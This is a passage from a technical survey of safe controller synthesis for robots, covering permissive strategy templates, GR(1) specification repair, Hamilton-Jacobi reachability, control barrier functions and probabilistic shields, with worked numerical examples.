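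The simpler templates are mainly used to combine rules. The designer computes a template for each rule and merges the lists of conditions. The result is correct unless the conditions conflict, for example because one rule makes every move in a live group co-live. If they do conflict, the algorithm adds the requirement that the robot eventually stop visiting the state where the conflict occurs, and computes the templates again. This can fail even when a solution exists. The paper gives a small game that the robot can win from every state, but for which the algorithm finds no winning state.

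Such failures did not occur in tests on about 1,400 games, which the researchers made by adding random rules to problems from a synthesis competition. When the rules arrived one at a time, the template tool averaged 91 milliseconds, against 208 for an existing solver that had to restart after each new rule. When all the rules were available from the start, the existing solver averaged 47 milliseconds and the template tool 60, although the template tool was faster on most games.

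The researchers also simulated faults by deleting random moves from more than 200 games. Most templates still worked without recomputation when 30% of the moves were missing. In the warehouse, a robot whose route to dock D is blocked could switch to dock C. However, the tests used abstract games, with no robots or learned policies.

### Random and simultaneous moves

The 2023 templates assume that the robot and its surroundings take turns and that nothing happens by chance. Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024), in *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*, add states where the next move is random and require the robot to satisfy its rule with probability 1. They give algorithms for five kinds of rule: staying in a set of states, reaching it, returning to it infinitely often, eventually staying in it for good, and parity rules, a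 general form that covers all of LTL. For parity rules, they replace each random state with a small game between the robot and its surroundings, compute an ordinary template, and remove the parts that belong to these small games.

Phalakarn and colleagues also propose a less restrictive way to turn a template into a policy. The 2023 method never uses co-live moves, although the template allows finitely many uses. In the new method, every move that is not forbidden starts with the same weight, and the robot picks moves with probabilities proportional to their weights. Each time the robot uses a co-live move, it multiplies that move's weight by a factor below 1. They argue that the probability of using the move infinitely often is therefore zero.

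This does not follow, because the weight shrinks only when the robot uses the move. If a state has one ordinary move and one co-live move, and the factor is ½, the co-live move has a probability of 1 in 1,025 after ten uses and keeps that probability until the next use. A robot that returns to the state forever will therefore use the move an eleventh time with probability 1, then a twelfth, and so on. The method also raises the weights of live moves, which can prevent the problem, but the templates for "eventually stay for good" contain no live groups. For such rules, the 2023 method is the safe choice. Shrinking the weight at every visit, whether or not the robot uses the move, would also solve the problem.

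*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the players take turns. In its example, two robots move around a small grid at the same time, each clockwise or anticlockwise, and the controlled robot has to enter a green region alone. The other robot can thwart any direction the controlled robot fixes in advance. If the controlled robot picks at random, giving both directions a positive probability, it eventually succeeds with probability 1.

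The template's conditions now apply to probabilities. For a live group, the sum over all visits of the probabilities that the policy gives to the required actions must be infinite, while for co-live actions the sum must be finite. A policy that takes a live action with probability 1/2 at the first visit, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on meets the live-group condition, because this sum grows without limit. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum is only 1, and the robot has a 29% chance of never taking the action.

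Anand and colleagues cover rules about staying in a set, returning to it forever and eventually staying in it for good. They prove that the safety templates are maximally permissive and that the other two kinds are not:

- For returning to a goal forever, they describe a policy that gives a required action a probability of 2⁻ⁿ at the n-th visit to one state and never uses it in another. They state that the policy wins with probability 1, yet its probabilities have a finite sum, so it violates the template.
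- For eventually staying in a set, they describe a game that the robot can win by choosing between two actions with equal probability. The template also requires a third action, which this policy never uses.

The remaining freedom can still be useful. Anand and colleagues simulated the two-robot example 10,000 times for each setting, with the other robot choosing its direction with a fixed but unknown probability. A policy with equal probabilities generally needed three steps to reach the green region alone. A policy that adjusted its probabilities based on the other robot's moves, while still following the template, could be noticeably faster. Their tool is often orders of magnitude slower than the one for turn-based games, partly because concurrent games are harder to solve.

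### Tasks that depend on the surroundings

The robot that waits for the crossing needs a specification that says what it may expect. A widely used form is Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), a fragment of LTL in which assumptions about the surroundings imply guarantees by the robot. Each side may contain conditions on the starting state, conditions on every single step, and any number of conditions of the form G F p, which means that p must hold again and again:

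(start ∧ G step ∧ G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (start′ ∧ G step′ ∧ G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ)

For a robot with an endless supply of parcels, a₁ could be "the crossing is open for long enough to get across" and g₁ could be "the robot delivers a parcel". The crossing rule would be one of the robot's step conditions. GR(1) synthesis takes time polynomial in the size of the game, while synthesis for full LTL can take doubly exponential time.

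An implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false. If the crossing stays closed forever, the robot satisfies the formula without delivering anything, which seems fair. But if any assumption about the surroundings fails, the formula also stops requiring the robot to stay off the closed crossing. A designer can avoid this by placing a safety rule outside the implication, provided the robot can obey the rule without the assumptions. Wen and colleagues do this in their four-corner example, where the robot must avoid collisions whether or not the other robot visits its corners. The robot could also satisfy the formula by making the assumption false itself, for instance by blocking the crossing, so the designer has to rule out such behaviour too.

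### Repairing a broken assumption

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that changes its specification when an assumption fails. One of its two test cases is a mine pump, which must run after the water gets high and must stay off after methane appears, because of the risk of explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other, and an ordinary shield's behaviour is undefined.

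The system monitors the assumptions and pauses normal operation when it detects a violation. A program that learns logical rules from examples then weakens the assumptions until they permit what has just happened. Next, a synthesis tool checks whether the controller can still keep all its guarantees. If not, the tool produces a counter-strategy, which shows how the surroundings could force a violation, and the learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees as well. This can take several rounds. For the mine pump, the repaired rule says that the pump must run after high water unless there is methane. This repair rests on the judgement that pumping in methane is the greater danger, because the logic alone does not determine which of the two rules to weaken.

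Georgescu and colleagues trained policies with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in a simulation where the assumption held, then tested them in one where it could fail. The table gives the share of runs that complied with the repaired rules and the average reward in the test.

| Controller | Compliance in training | Compliance in the test | Reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
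| DQN with a fixed shield for both rules | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| DQN with the adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller from the repaired rules, no learning | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |

The adaptive shield restored compliance with little loss of reward, and the learned policy inside it did much better than a fixed controller that satisfied the same rules. The fixed shield's score of zero exaggerates how badly it did, because a single violation makes the whole run count as a failure, and this policy spent about 99% of its time in states without a contradiction.

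The second test case was the submarine game *Seaquest*. The specification assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test, consumption doubled once the supply fell to 48 units. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every run with the fixed shield and in none with the adaptive shield. It scored 59 points on average with the adaptive shield, compared with 76 with a shield that used the correct oxygen model from the start. Two algorithms that learn to respect constraints during training, without a shield, also kept the submarine supplied but scored only about 20.

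*Seaquest* also requires the submarine to keep rescuing divers at four depths. In the published log of one repair, the system dropped the two deepest levels from the specification. This makes sense because, at the doubled rate, a full tank of 64 units lasts 32 steps, while a return trip to the third level takes 34. The repaired guarantee is correct, but it covers only two of the original four depths.

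Georgescu and colleagues prove that the shield keeps the task achievable from every state the robot visits, as long as the assumptions hold, but they state that it does not force the robot to complete the task. A shielded policy can therefore postpone the rescue forever. The success rates for *Seaquest* measure only compliance with the oxygen rule, and those for the mine pump measure only compliance with its two safety rules.

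The repair procedure always finds a specification that the controller can satisfy from its current state, but only because it may weaken the guarantees as far as necessary, even to a formula that is always true. It also cannot detect every broken assumption. In an extended version of the mine-pump problem, the controller must eventually clear high water whenever it occurs. This is possible only under the assumption that the mine is free of methane for two consecutive steps infinitely often. No finite observation can refute that assumption, so the monitor can only issue a warning when such a window has not occurred for a long time, and the warning does not trigger a repair.

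## Proofs for continuous motion: control sets from reachability analysis

A real vehicle's position, heading, speed, steering and acceleration can each take any value in a range, so the deletion algorithm cannot check every state and move one by one. Instead, a program can compute a function that is negative or zero wherever the vehicle can still obey the rule, and derive the allowed inputs from the function's slope.

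Suppose again that a robot is driving towards a closed crossing. It is d metres away, its speed is v metres per second, and it can choose any acceleration u between −2 and 2 m/s². With the hardest braking it travels another v²/4 metres before it stops, so it can stay off the crossing as long as d is at least v²/4. At 4 m/s it needs 4 metres. The function

V(d, v) = v²/4 − d

gives the number of metres by which the robot would overshoot the line despite braking as hard as it can. A negative value means that it has room to spare.

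### Tubes, invariant sets and value functions

Few models have such a simple solution. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after a type of partial differential equation, computes the function numerically. Jiang, Arfvidsson and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Completion of Complex Tasks via Temporal Logic Trees and Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, use it to find two kinds of sets:

- The backward reachable tube of a target set, under a constraint set, contains every state from which some choice of inputs brings the robot to the target within a fixed time horizon and keeps it in the constraint set until it arrives.
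- The control-invariant set of a constraint set contains every state from which some choice of inputs keeps the robot in the constraint set for the whole horizon.

The computation starts from signed distances. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from state x to the target, counted as negative inside it, and let c(x) be the same for the constraint set. The program works backwards from the end of the horizon in small time steps. For each state it finds V′, the lowest value that the robot can reach one step later, and then sets the value V as follows:

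- to stay in the constraint set: V = max(c(x), V′)
- to reach the target: V = min(ℓ(x), V′)
- to reach the target and stay in the constraint set until then: V = min(ℓ(x), max(c(x), V′))

At the end of the horizon there is no later step, so V is c(x) in the first case and ℓ(x) in the other two. The tube or invariant set consists of the states where V is at most zero. If disturbances such as wind can push the robot, V′ is the lowest value the robot can guarantee under the worst disturbance.

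As the time step shrinks to zero, these rules become differential equations. For reaching a target, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give the equation

min { ∂V/∂t + min over u, max over disturbances of ∇V·f , ℓ − V } = 0

where f is the robot's rate of motion, ∇V is the slope of V across the states, and ∇V·f is therefore the rate at which motion changes the value. The term ℓ − V does the job of the comparison with ℓ(x) at every step. The corresponding equation for avoiding an obstacle, as Jiang and colleagues print it, has no such term. Taken literally, it would describe only where the vehicle is at the end of the horizon, so a car that drove through an obstacle and out again would count as safe.

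### One computation for each operator

A temporal logic tree breaks a formula into its operators, with one set of states computed for each part. *Temporal Logic Trees for Model Checking and Control Synthesis* (Gao, Abate and colleagues, 2020) introduced these trees for discrete-time systems. Jiang and colleagues build them for continuous time using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

| Part of the formula | Set of states |
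|---|---|
| Proposition p | States where p is true |
| φ₁ U φ₂ | Backward reachable tube of the set for φ₂, constrained to the set for φ₁ |
| F φ | Backward reachable tube of the set for φ, without a constraint |
| G φ | Control-invariant set of the set for φ |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | Union of the two sets |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | Intersection of the two sets |
| ¬φ | Complement of the set for φ |

The program starts with the propositions and works up to the root, which holds the set for the whole formula. If that set is empty, the program has found no state from which the robot can carry out the task.

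Jiang and colleagues use LTL over finite traces, which here end at the horizon, so the robot cannot wait forever. At the horizon, the value equals the distance to the target, so a robot that has kept the value at or below zero until then must have reached it.

Without a deadline, keeping a formula satisfiable does not guarantee that the robot completes the task. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) confirms this for a filter that changes an action only if that action would make the formula impossible to satisfy. The paper proves that the filter always keeps the formula satisfiable. The filter also guarantees that the robot completes the task if the formula contains no "until" operator ("eventually" counts as one) or if every "until" has a time limit.

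They also tried the filter on a small Crazyflie drone, whose policy only steered it toward a worksite. The formula required the drone to reach the worksite within 50 time units, fetch a key before passing any door, keep visiting two places and avoid obstacles. Only the drone with the filter for the full formula succeeded. The unfiltered drone and one with a filter for obstacles alone crashed or got stuck. But the rules about the key and the repeated visits had no time limits, so the completion theorem does not cover this formula.

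Tasks with several deadlines require a chain of computations. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) defines a task that includes the five standard ones as special cases. The robot must reach a target by a final time or be in a given set of states at that time, and it must respect a constraint until it does one or the other. If the given set contains the states from which the robot can still complete a second task, one value function covers both tasks exactly. For example, a warehouse robot might have to make a delivery within ten minutes or, at minute ten, be somewhere from which it can still reach its charger by minute twenty.

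### From the value function to the allowed inputs

Jiang and colleagues assume that the robot's motion has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the inputs u enter linearly. For a short time step Δt, a first-order expansion predicts the next value:

V(next) ≈ V + Δt·(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x) + ∇V·g(x)u)

The robot stays in the tube if this is at most zero. Collecting the terms without u in a and the factors that multiply u in b gives

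a + b·u ≤ 0

with a = V + Δt·(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x)) and b = Δt·g(x)ᵀ∇V. The inputs that satisfy this inequality form a half-space. Together with the robot's own input limits, they make up the least-restrictive control set.

The car in Jiang and colleagues' example has five states: two position coordinates, heading, steering angle and speed. Its inputs are the steering rate and the acceleration, which directly change only the steering angle and the speed. The two entries of b are therefore the slopes of V in the steering angle and in the speed, each multiplied by Δt. If steering rate is plotted against acceleration, the allowed inputs lie on one side of a straight line. Near the edge of the tube, the car may be able to accelerate only if it also steers away from the kerb.

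For the robot at the crossing, a is V + Δt·v and b is Δt·v/2. The value does not change with time here, as long as enough of the horizon remains for the robot to stop. At 4 m/s with a time step of 0.1 seconds, the constraint becomes u ≤ 5(d − 4.4).

Jiang and colleagues also state a stricter condition, that the value must never rise:

∂V/∂t + ∇V·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ 0

At the crossing this is v + (v/2)u ≤ 0, which permits only the hardest braking, at any distance.

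| Distance d (m) | Value V | Allowed u if V must never rise | Allowed u if V must stay at or below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | −6.0 | −2 | −2 to 2 |
| 4.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −2 to 0.5 |
| 4.2 | −0.2 | −2 | −2 to −1 |
| 4.0 | 0.0 | −2 | −2 |

Under the first condition, a robot ten metres away would brake at once and stop six metres short of the line. With a deadline, the difference between the two conditions can be smaller. Suppose a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s has 30 seconds left to reach a round dock whose edge is 10 metres away and whose centre is 12 metres away. The value is then −2, the signed distance at the centre. Under the first condition, the value may never rise, so the robot can spend 18 seconds on something else but must then drive to the centre at full speed. Under the second, the value only has to stay at or below zero, so the robot can spend 20 seconds on something else and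 still have just enough time to reach the edge. Only the second condition is really "least-restrictive", and Jiang and colleagues' published code uses it.

Borquez and colleagues connect the two conditions by requiring that the value V rise no faster than −γV, where the designer chooses γ. Setting γ to 0 gives the stricter condition, and setting it to 1/Δt gives the half-space a + b·u ≤ 0. They prove that if V is differentiable, then for any γ some input always satisfies the requirement, and every such input keeps the target reachable. They simulated a rocket that had to reach a landing pad within one second. With a γ of 0.05, the filter was very cautious and used a lot of thrust. With a γ of 50, it let the rocket drift to the edge of the tube before correcting its course. The total cost was lowest with a γ of about 1.

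A learned policy can use the half-space in a simple way. If it proposes an input u₀ that breaks the constraint, the nearest input that satisfies it is

u₀ − ((a + b·u₀)/|b|²)·b

If this exceeds the robot's steering or acceleration limits, a small optimisation finds the nearest input that satisfies both. For example, if the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² at 4.2 metres from the crossing, the robot would have to brake at 1 m/s² instead.

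### Which errors are safe

Numerical solutions are never exact, so the direction of the error matters. Suppose a robot moving at 4 m/s needs 4 metres to stop. If the program computes 4.3 metres, the computed safe set is an under-approximation, and the robot only brakes earlier than necessary. If it computes 3.7 metres, the set is an over-approximation and includes states from which the robot will end up on the crossing. The set at the root of the tree must therefore be an under-approximation.

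Negation turns an over-approximation into an under-approximation, and vice versa, because the complement of a set that is too large is too small. To under-approximate the states from which a robot can stop, a program has to over-approximate the states from which the robot cannot stop. Jiang and colleagues point out that numerical solvers can over- or under-approximate a set as required.

The program treats the set for ¬φ as the exact complement of the set for φ. This is correct for a proposition, since the state alone determines whether it is true, but not for a task. A robot at a junction may be able to drive to a dock or away from it, so it can satisfy either "eventually at the dock" or its negation. The complement contains only the states from which the robot cannot reach the dock, so the set for the negation is too small. This is safe in itself, but a set that the program labels as an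 over-approximation may then lack states it should contain. A designer can avoid the problem by rewriting the formula so that negations apply only to propositions, for example G ¬p instead of ¬F p.

Whether it is safe to over-approximate or under-approximate a set also depends on what the set is for. Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, check a system whose inputs are uncertain rather than chosen. They compute an enclosure of all the states the system might reach, working forwards in time. An over-approximation is safe here because if everything in the larger set satisfies the formula, so does the real system. An enclosure that is too large can cause false alarms, so their program automatically refines the time steps and other settings until it can prove that the system satisfies the formula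 or produce a real violation.

### Intersections that leak

Suppose dock C is 12 metres to the left of a robot and dock D is 12 metres to the right. The robot's top speed is 1 m/s, and it must visit both docks within 20 seconds. It can reach either dock in 12 seconds, so its state is in both the tube for C and the tube for D, and therefore in their intersection. But visiting both docks takes at least 36 seconds, so no single choice of inputs completes the task.

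The intersection of two satisfaction sets may over-approximate the satisfaction set of the conjunction, even if both original sets are exact. Control engineers call this the leaking-corner problem.

Jiang and colleagues give an algorithm that detects such cases. It labels each set in the tree as exact, too large, too small or invalid:

- A union of two exact sets is exact.
- A negation swaps "too large" and "too small".
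- An intersection counts as too large, or as invalid if one of its parts is already too small, because the two errors could then point in opposite directions.

The guarantee applies if the root ends up with the label "too small". Intersections of plain propositions, such as "on the road and below the speed limit", cannot leak, but the algorithm as printed treats all intersections alike, so the designer must put these combinations into the tree as finished sets.

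The algorithm does not repair a leak, but rewriting the formula often does. Visiting both docks means reaching C at a moment when D is still reachable in the remaining time, or the other way round:

F (C ∧ F D) ∨ F (D ∧ F C)

Each intersection is now exact because it combines a task with a proposition whose truth depends only on the current state. In the same way, "always stay off the closed crossing and eventually deliver" becomes "stay off the closed crossing until delivering in a state from which the robot can continue to stay off it". For a large class of formulas, So and colleagues use rewritings of this kind.

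### A simulated parking task

Jiang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that had to park near an intersection in the Swedish town of Eskilstuna. Two parking spots were free, and the car could reach them by a left or a right pass through the car park. The specification was a disjunction of two "until" formulas, each of which required the car to stay on the street or in one of the passes until it reached an empty spot. The propositions also limited heading and speed. The speed had to be between 0.4 and 1.0 on one stretch of the street and between 0.3 and 0.6 on the next, so stopping there would have violated the limits.

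Building the tree for a 30-second horizon took 65 seconds on a powerful desktop computer with a graphics processor. Computing a control set during the drive took 18 milliseconds on average, fast enough for about 55 updates per second.

While the car was entering the car park, the researchers blocked the left pass. The program deleted the left branch of the tree and took its control sets from the right branch alone. The set of permitted states shrank, the limits on steering and acceleration tightened, and the car switched to the right pass. It could react within one update because the tree already included the right pass. An obstacle that no branch covered would require a new tree, and computing it would take more than twice as long as the whole manoeuvre.

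After such a deletion, the guarantee holds only if the car is still in the tube of the remaining branch, with enough time left. A car that has already driven far into the left pass might have no permitted inputs. The simulation covers one favourable case, without a learned policy or disturbances.

### Disturbances, time steps and grids

Under the theorem behind the parking example, a car that starts in the root set and always applies permitted inputs will complete the task, but the theorem's model has no disturbance term. If the robot at the crossing brakes at only 1.5 m/s² because the floor is dusty, it needs 5.33 metres to stop from 4 m/s. A robot that relied on the undisturbed model and started braking 4 metres from the line would stop 1.33 metres past it.

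Borquez and colleagues include the worst disturbance within known bounds, which would make the robot brake at 5.33 metres. If the bounds are uncertain, the calculation can instead find the largest disturbance under which a robot could still satisfy its formula. Verhagen and colleagues, whose work Tumova and colleagues summarise, did this for an underwater vehicle, so that an operator can compare the result with the current in the water.

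When disturbances act on the system, a value of exactly zero may not guarantee success. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) corrects the theorems that relate the sign of the value to the outcome. In one counterexample, a point drifts steadily forwards and should hit a single-point target. The controller and the disturbance can each push it sideways at any speed up to 1, and the disturbance can react instantly. The value at the start is zero, which one published theorem counted as success, yet the disturbance can always make the point miss. The corrected theorem treats targets as open sets and obstacles as closed sets, and it requires the value to be strictly on the side of zero that indicates success. It also requires the velocities that the disturbance can cause to form a convex set. The paper describes these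 issues as no immediate concern for practitioners, and a small safety margin around zero avoids the harmful case.

Time steps cause a more practical error, because the half-space comes from a first-order approximation. Suppose the robot is 4.81 metres from the crossing and moving at 4 m/s. The constraint allows the full acceleration of 2 m/s², since 5(4.81 − 4.4) is 2.05. After 0.1 seconds, the robot is 4.40 metres away and moving at 4.2 m/s. It needs 4.41 metres to stop, so it will cross the line by a centimetre even though the filter approved every input. In this model the approximation is never off by more than 2 centimetres per step, so a margin of that size would solve the problem, provided the robot brakes fully whenever no input satisfies the stricter constraint. The simulated rocket of Borquez and colleagues had the same problem with most of the filters, narrowly missing the landing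 pad because the filter reacted one time step late.

The program also stores the value function only at grid points and estimates its slope from neighbouring points. This estimate is poor where the function has a kink, for example where passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing it on the right. The proofs of Borquez and colleagues assume there are no kinks.

The guarantee also ends at the horizon. Half a second before the horizon, a robot moving at 4 m/s needs to be only 1.75 metres from the crossing to stay off it until then. The computed set therefore includes states in which a violation shortly after the horizon is unavoidable. This does not matter for a parked car. A robot that keeps driving needs a longer horizon or a rule that it must end in a state where it can stop.

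### More dimensions

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 30 points per dimension, a five-state vehicle requires 24 million grid points and a six-state vehicle 729 million. Two five-state vehicles that must avoid each other require 590 trillion. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at about five dimensions. Graphics processors and better software have made such computations much faster, as in Jiang and colleagues' 65-second computation for a five-state car, but one or two additional states would cancel the speedup.

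Chen and Tomlin avoid the growth in computation for systems that consist of independent parts, such as a drone whose motion along one axis does not affect its motion along another. They solve each part separately and reconstruct the full solution exactly. A car cannot be split this way because its heading and speed together determine how its position changes.

Neural networks can replace the grid. For the six-state rocket, Borquez and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to satisfy the differential equation in about two hours. *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis* (2026) applies the same idea to the "eventually" and "until" operators of STL formulas. Training effort depends on the complexity of the value function, not on grid resolution. However, a network can overestimate or underestimate the value function, so the set it describes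 is no longer a proven under-approximation. Borquez and colleagues bounded the error by testing random samples, which gives a guarantee with high confidence instead of certainty.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the large computation if an engineer can find a suitable formula by hand. It is a function h that is at least zero in the safe states, and in each of them some input must satisfy

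∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh

This is the condition of Borquez and colleagues with h = −V, so a differentiable value function provides a barrier function. One designed by hand may fail. For the robot at the crossing, the distance d fails because it is still positive one metre from the line at 4 m/s, when the robot can no longer stop in time. The function d − v²/4 works because it accounts for the limited brakes. Tumova and colleagues call finding valid barrier functions under input limits a difficult and open problem.

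For STL tasks with deadlines, the barrier can change over time. Suppose a robot starts 14 metres from its charger and must be within 2 metres of it by minute 20. The function

h(d, t) = (12 − 0.6t) + (2 − d)

is zero at the start, with t in minutes. Keeping it at or above zero confines the robot to a circle around the charger that shrinks from 14 metres to 2. After ten minutes, the robot may be at most 8 metres away. If its top speed is 30 metres per minute, it could in fact be 302 metres away and still arrive in time, so this barrier is far from least restrictive. Barrier functions also handle only some STL formulas. Disjunctions are particularly difficult, because they create kinks.

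Yüksel and colleagues build a less restrictive barrier for robots that can move in any direction at once. It measures spare time, which is the time left before the deadline minus the longest the trip could take. For example, a robot has 90 seconds to reach a charger that is 40 metres away and can move at up to 0.2 m/s. The robot's top speed is 1.2 m/s, but a disturbance can slow it by up to 0.2 m/s. In the worst case, the charger moves another 18 metres away over the 90 seconds, so the trip takes 58 seconds and leaves 32 to spare. For several targets, the program first finds an order in which the robot can visit them all on time, then adds the worst-case trip times between them and applies the barrier with the least spare time. At each step, it makes the smallest correction to the policy's control input that satisfies the barrier condition.

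If the robot's speed limit makes this impossible, a slack variable ε relaxes the condition at a high penalty. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the robot is then at most ε/γ time steps late. The proof treats ε as a constant, so the bound holds with ε set to its largest value during the run. Nothing limits that value in advance.

The simulated tests used soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the first task, the robot monitored a goal region and had to visit one of two moving chargers within every window of 90 time steps. During training, 99.56% of episodes satisfied the STL specification. The second task had stricter deadlines, two randomly moving targets where the robot had to stay for ten steps, and a charger that moved in a circle. In this task, 95.2% of episodes satisfied the specification, and the failures were mostly due to the robot arriving late. Both policies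 earned less reward than one without the STL specification, because the robot had to keep leaving the rewarding area.

This spare-time formula does not apply directly to a car, which may have to turn before it can drive towards the charger. Yüksel and colleagues suggest adding a cautious estimate of the turning time, but leave the full reachability analysis for such vehicles to future work.

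## Guarantees that allow a small probability of violation

The proofs so far treat every event in the model as a move an opponent might make. This works badly when almost everything a robot does carries a small risk. If the wheels slip once in 10,000 steps and a slip can push the robot onto a closed crossing, the deletion algorithm removes every state near the crossing, however rare slips are. An engineer may instead accept a small probability of violation, such as 1% per shift, and look for an envelope that keeps the total risk below that limit.

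### Risk over a whole run

In a Markov decision process, the policy and the transition probabilities together determine how likely a run is to satisfy an LTL formula φ. The specification

P≥1−p(φ)

requires this probability to be at least 1 − p. If φ is the crossing rule and p is 0.1, the robot may break the rule in at most 10% of runs on average. A limit of p = 0 leads back to the envelopes of the deletion algorithm, since any violation that can happen in a finite model has a positive probability.

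The limit on the probability of violation applies to a whole run, so the length of the run matters. A robot with a violation risk of 0.1% per shift has a 63% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 shifts. Over an unlimited run, the probability of a violation often approaches 1. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues therefore calculate risks only a limited number of steps ahead (ten in their experiments) in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018).

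### Five crossings

Suppose a delivery route has five crossings. At each one, the robot can take a shortcut with a 4% chance of violating the rule or a detour with no risk. The chance of a violation over the whole route must not exceed 10%. A robot that takes n shortcuts violates the rule with probability 1 − 0.96ⁿ.

| Shortcuts | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 11.5% |
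| 4 | 15.1% |
| 5 | 18.5% |

A fixed limit on the risk of each action does not solve this problem. If the limit is 4% or more, the robot is allowed to take all five shortcuts, which would bring the total risk above 10%. If the limit is lower, the robot is not allowed to take any, although two would be acceptable.

After two shortcuts, the robot may take a third with probability q as long as 1 − 0.96²·(1 − 0.04q) is at most 0.1, so q can be at most about 0.59. Whether the robot may take the shortcut at the third crossing therefore depends on what it did at the first two, which cannot be determined from its current position.

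Jansen and colleagues' shield has no such memory. It calculates each action's risk as if the robot will act as safely as possible afterwards. It allows an action if δ times this risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action, where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At the crossings, the safest action has no risk, so the shield blocks every shortcut if δ is positive and none if δ = 0. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the rule with high probability. Calculating the risk from the worst later choices instead would give a guarantee, but could leave the robot without any allowed action.

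Such a shield can still prevent many accidents. In a simulated warehouse, a learning fork-lift had to deliver packages without colliding with other fork-lifts. Over 300 training episodes, it succeeded in 16% without a shield, 31% with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71% with a shield at eight crossings. But 29% of episodes still ended in a collision, and the method gives no bound on the collision rate. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents a recent tool that also computes a risk for every state and action and turns it into a yes-or-no mask.

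One remedy is to give each time step its own allowance. *RECREG* (2026) proves that the total limit holds if these allowances add up to no more than the limit, provided a backup policy can meet the limit from the start. Allowances of 4%, 4% and 2% would let the robot take the first two shortcuts. But a robot that didn't need the first shortcut couldn't save that allowance for the fourth.

### Fixed sets of actions for uncertain models

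A designer can also compute a multi-strategy, which is a fixed set of allowed actions for each state, chosen so that no combination of them exceeds the limit. In the crossings example, a multi-strategy could allow the shortcuts at the first two crossings and only detours at the other three. The designer must choose one of the ten possible pairs of crossings before the robot sets off.

In *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) compute multi-strategies for models in which each transition probability is known only to lie in some interval. In their example, a robot's fast action reaches the goal with probability 0.78, give or take 0.1. A slower action is less risky, but the robot has to use it twice. If the robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.65, the multi-strategy can contain only the fast action, whose worst-case probability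 is 0.68. If the requirement is lowered to 0.6, the multi-strategy can contain both actions.

Their program has a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state and maximises the number of allowed actions under the worst transition probabilities. For a warehouse model with 11,012 states and a limit on expected cost, it kept 99.98% of the available choices and took 0.7 seconds. But computing time can grow quickly with model size. For a semi-autonomous vehicle, increasing the model from 279 to 567 states raised the time from 0.6 seconds to 43 minutes.

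Huynh and colleagues take the intervals as given. Reed and Lahijanian (2024) learn them from data in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, for robots with continuous states and unknown dynamics. They tested the method on several systems, including a simulated spacecraft. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider this shield sound but too conservative, because it also fixes a set of allowed actions for each state.

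### Risks on the path not taken

A shield that tracks the past can still fail to be both safe and fully permissive. Suppose that traffic sends a robot into the north or the south aisle with equal probability. Each aisle has a shortcut with a 20% risk and a safe detour, and the overall limit is 10%. A policy that takes only the north shortcut, or only the south one, has a total risk of 10%, but a policy that takes the shortcut in whichever aisle it enters has a total risk of 20%.

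When the robot is about to take the shortcut in the north aisle, its history doesn't show whether it would have taken the one in the south aisle. A shield that permits both shortcuts therefore permits the unsafe policy, which takes both, and a shield that blocks either one interferes with a safy policy that takes only that one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of this form to prove that, for any limit on the probability of violation strictly between 0 and 1, there are models for which no shield can both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy unchanged.

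They propose "saturated" shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any other policy. To approximate such a shield, a program starts with only the safest actions and goes through a log of choices a policy has proposed. It adds each choice that keeps the worst-case total risk within the limit. In the aisle example, the first shortcut in the log uses the whole risk allowance.

Heck and colleagues tested this on a power-management task where a device should serve many requests before its battery runs out. A greedy policy had a 47.9% probability of violation, against a limit of 5%. A shield with a fixed limit for each action blocked none of its actions. A shield that tolerated no avoidable risk reduced the probability to zero and allowed 77.1% of the policy's actions. The shield built from a log reached the 5% limit and allowed 84.8%. All these shields require exact transition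 probabilities.

### A violation budget

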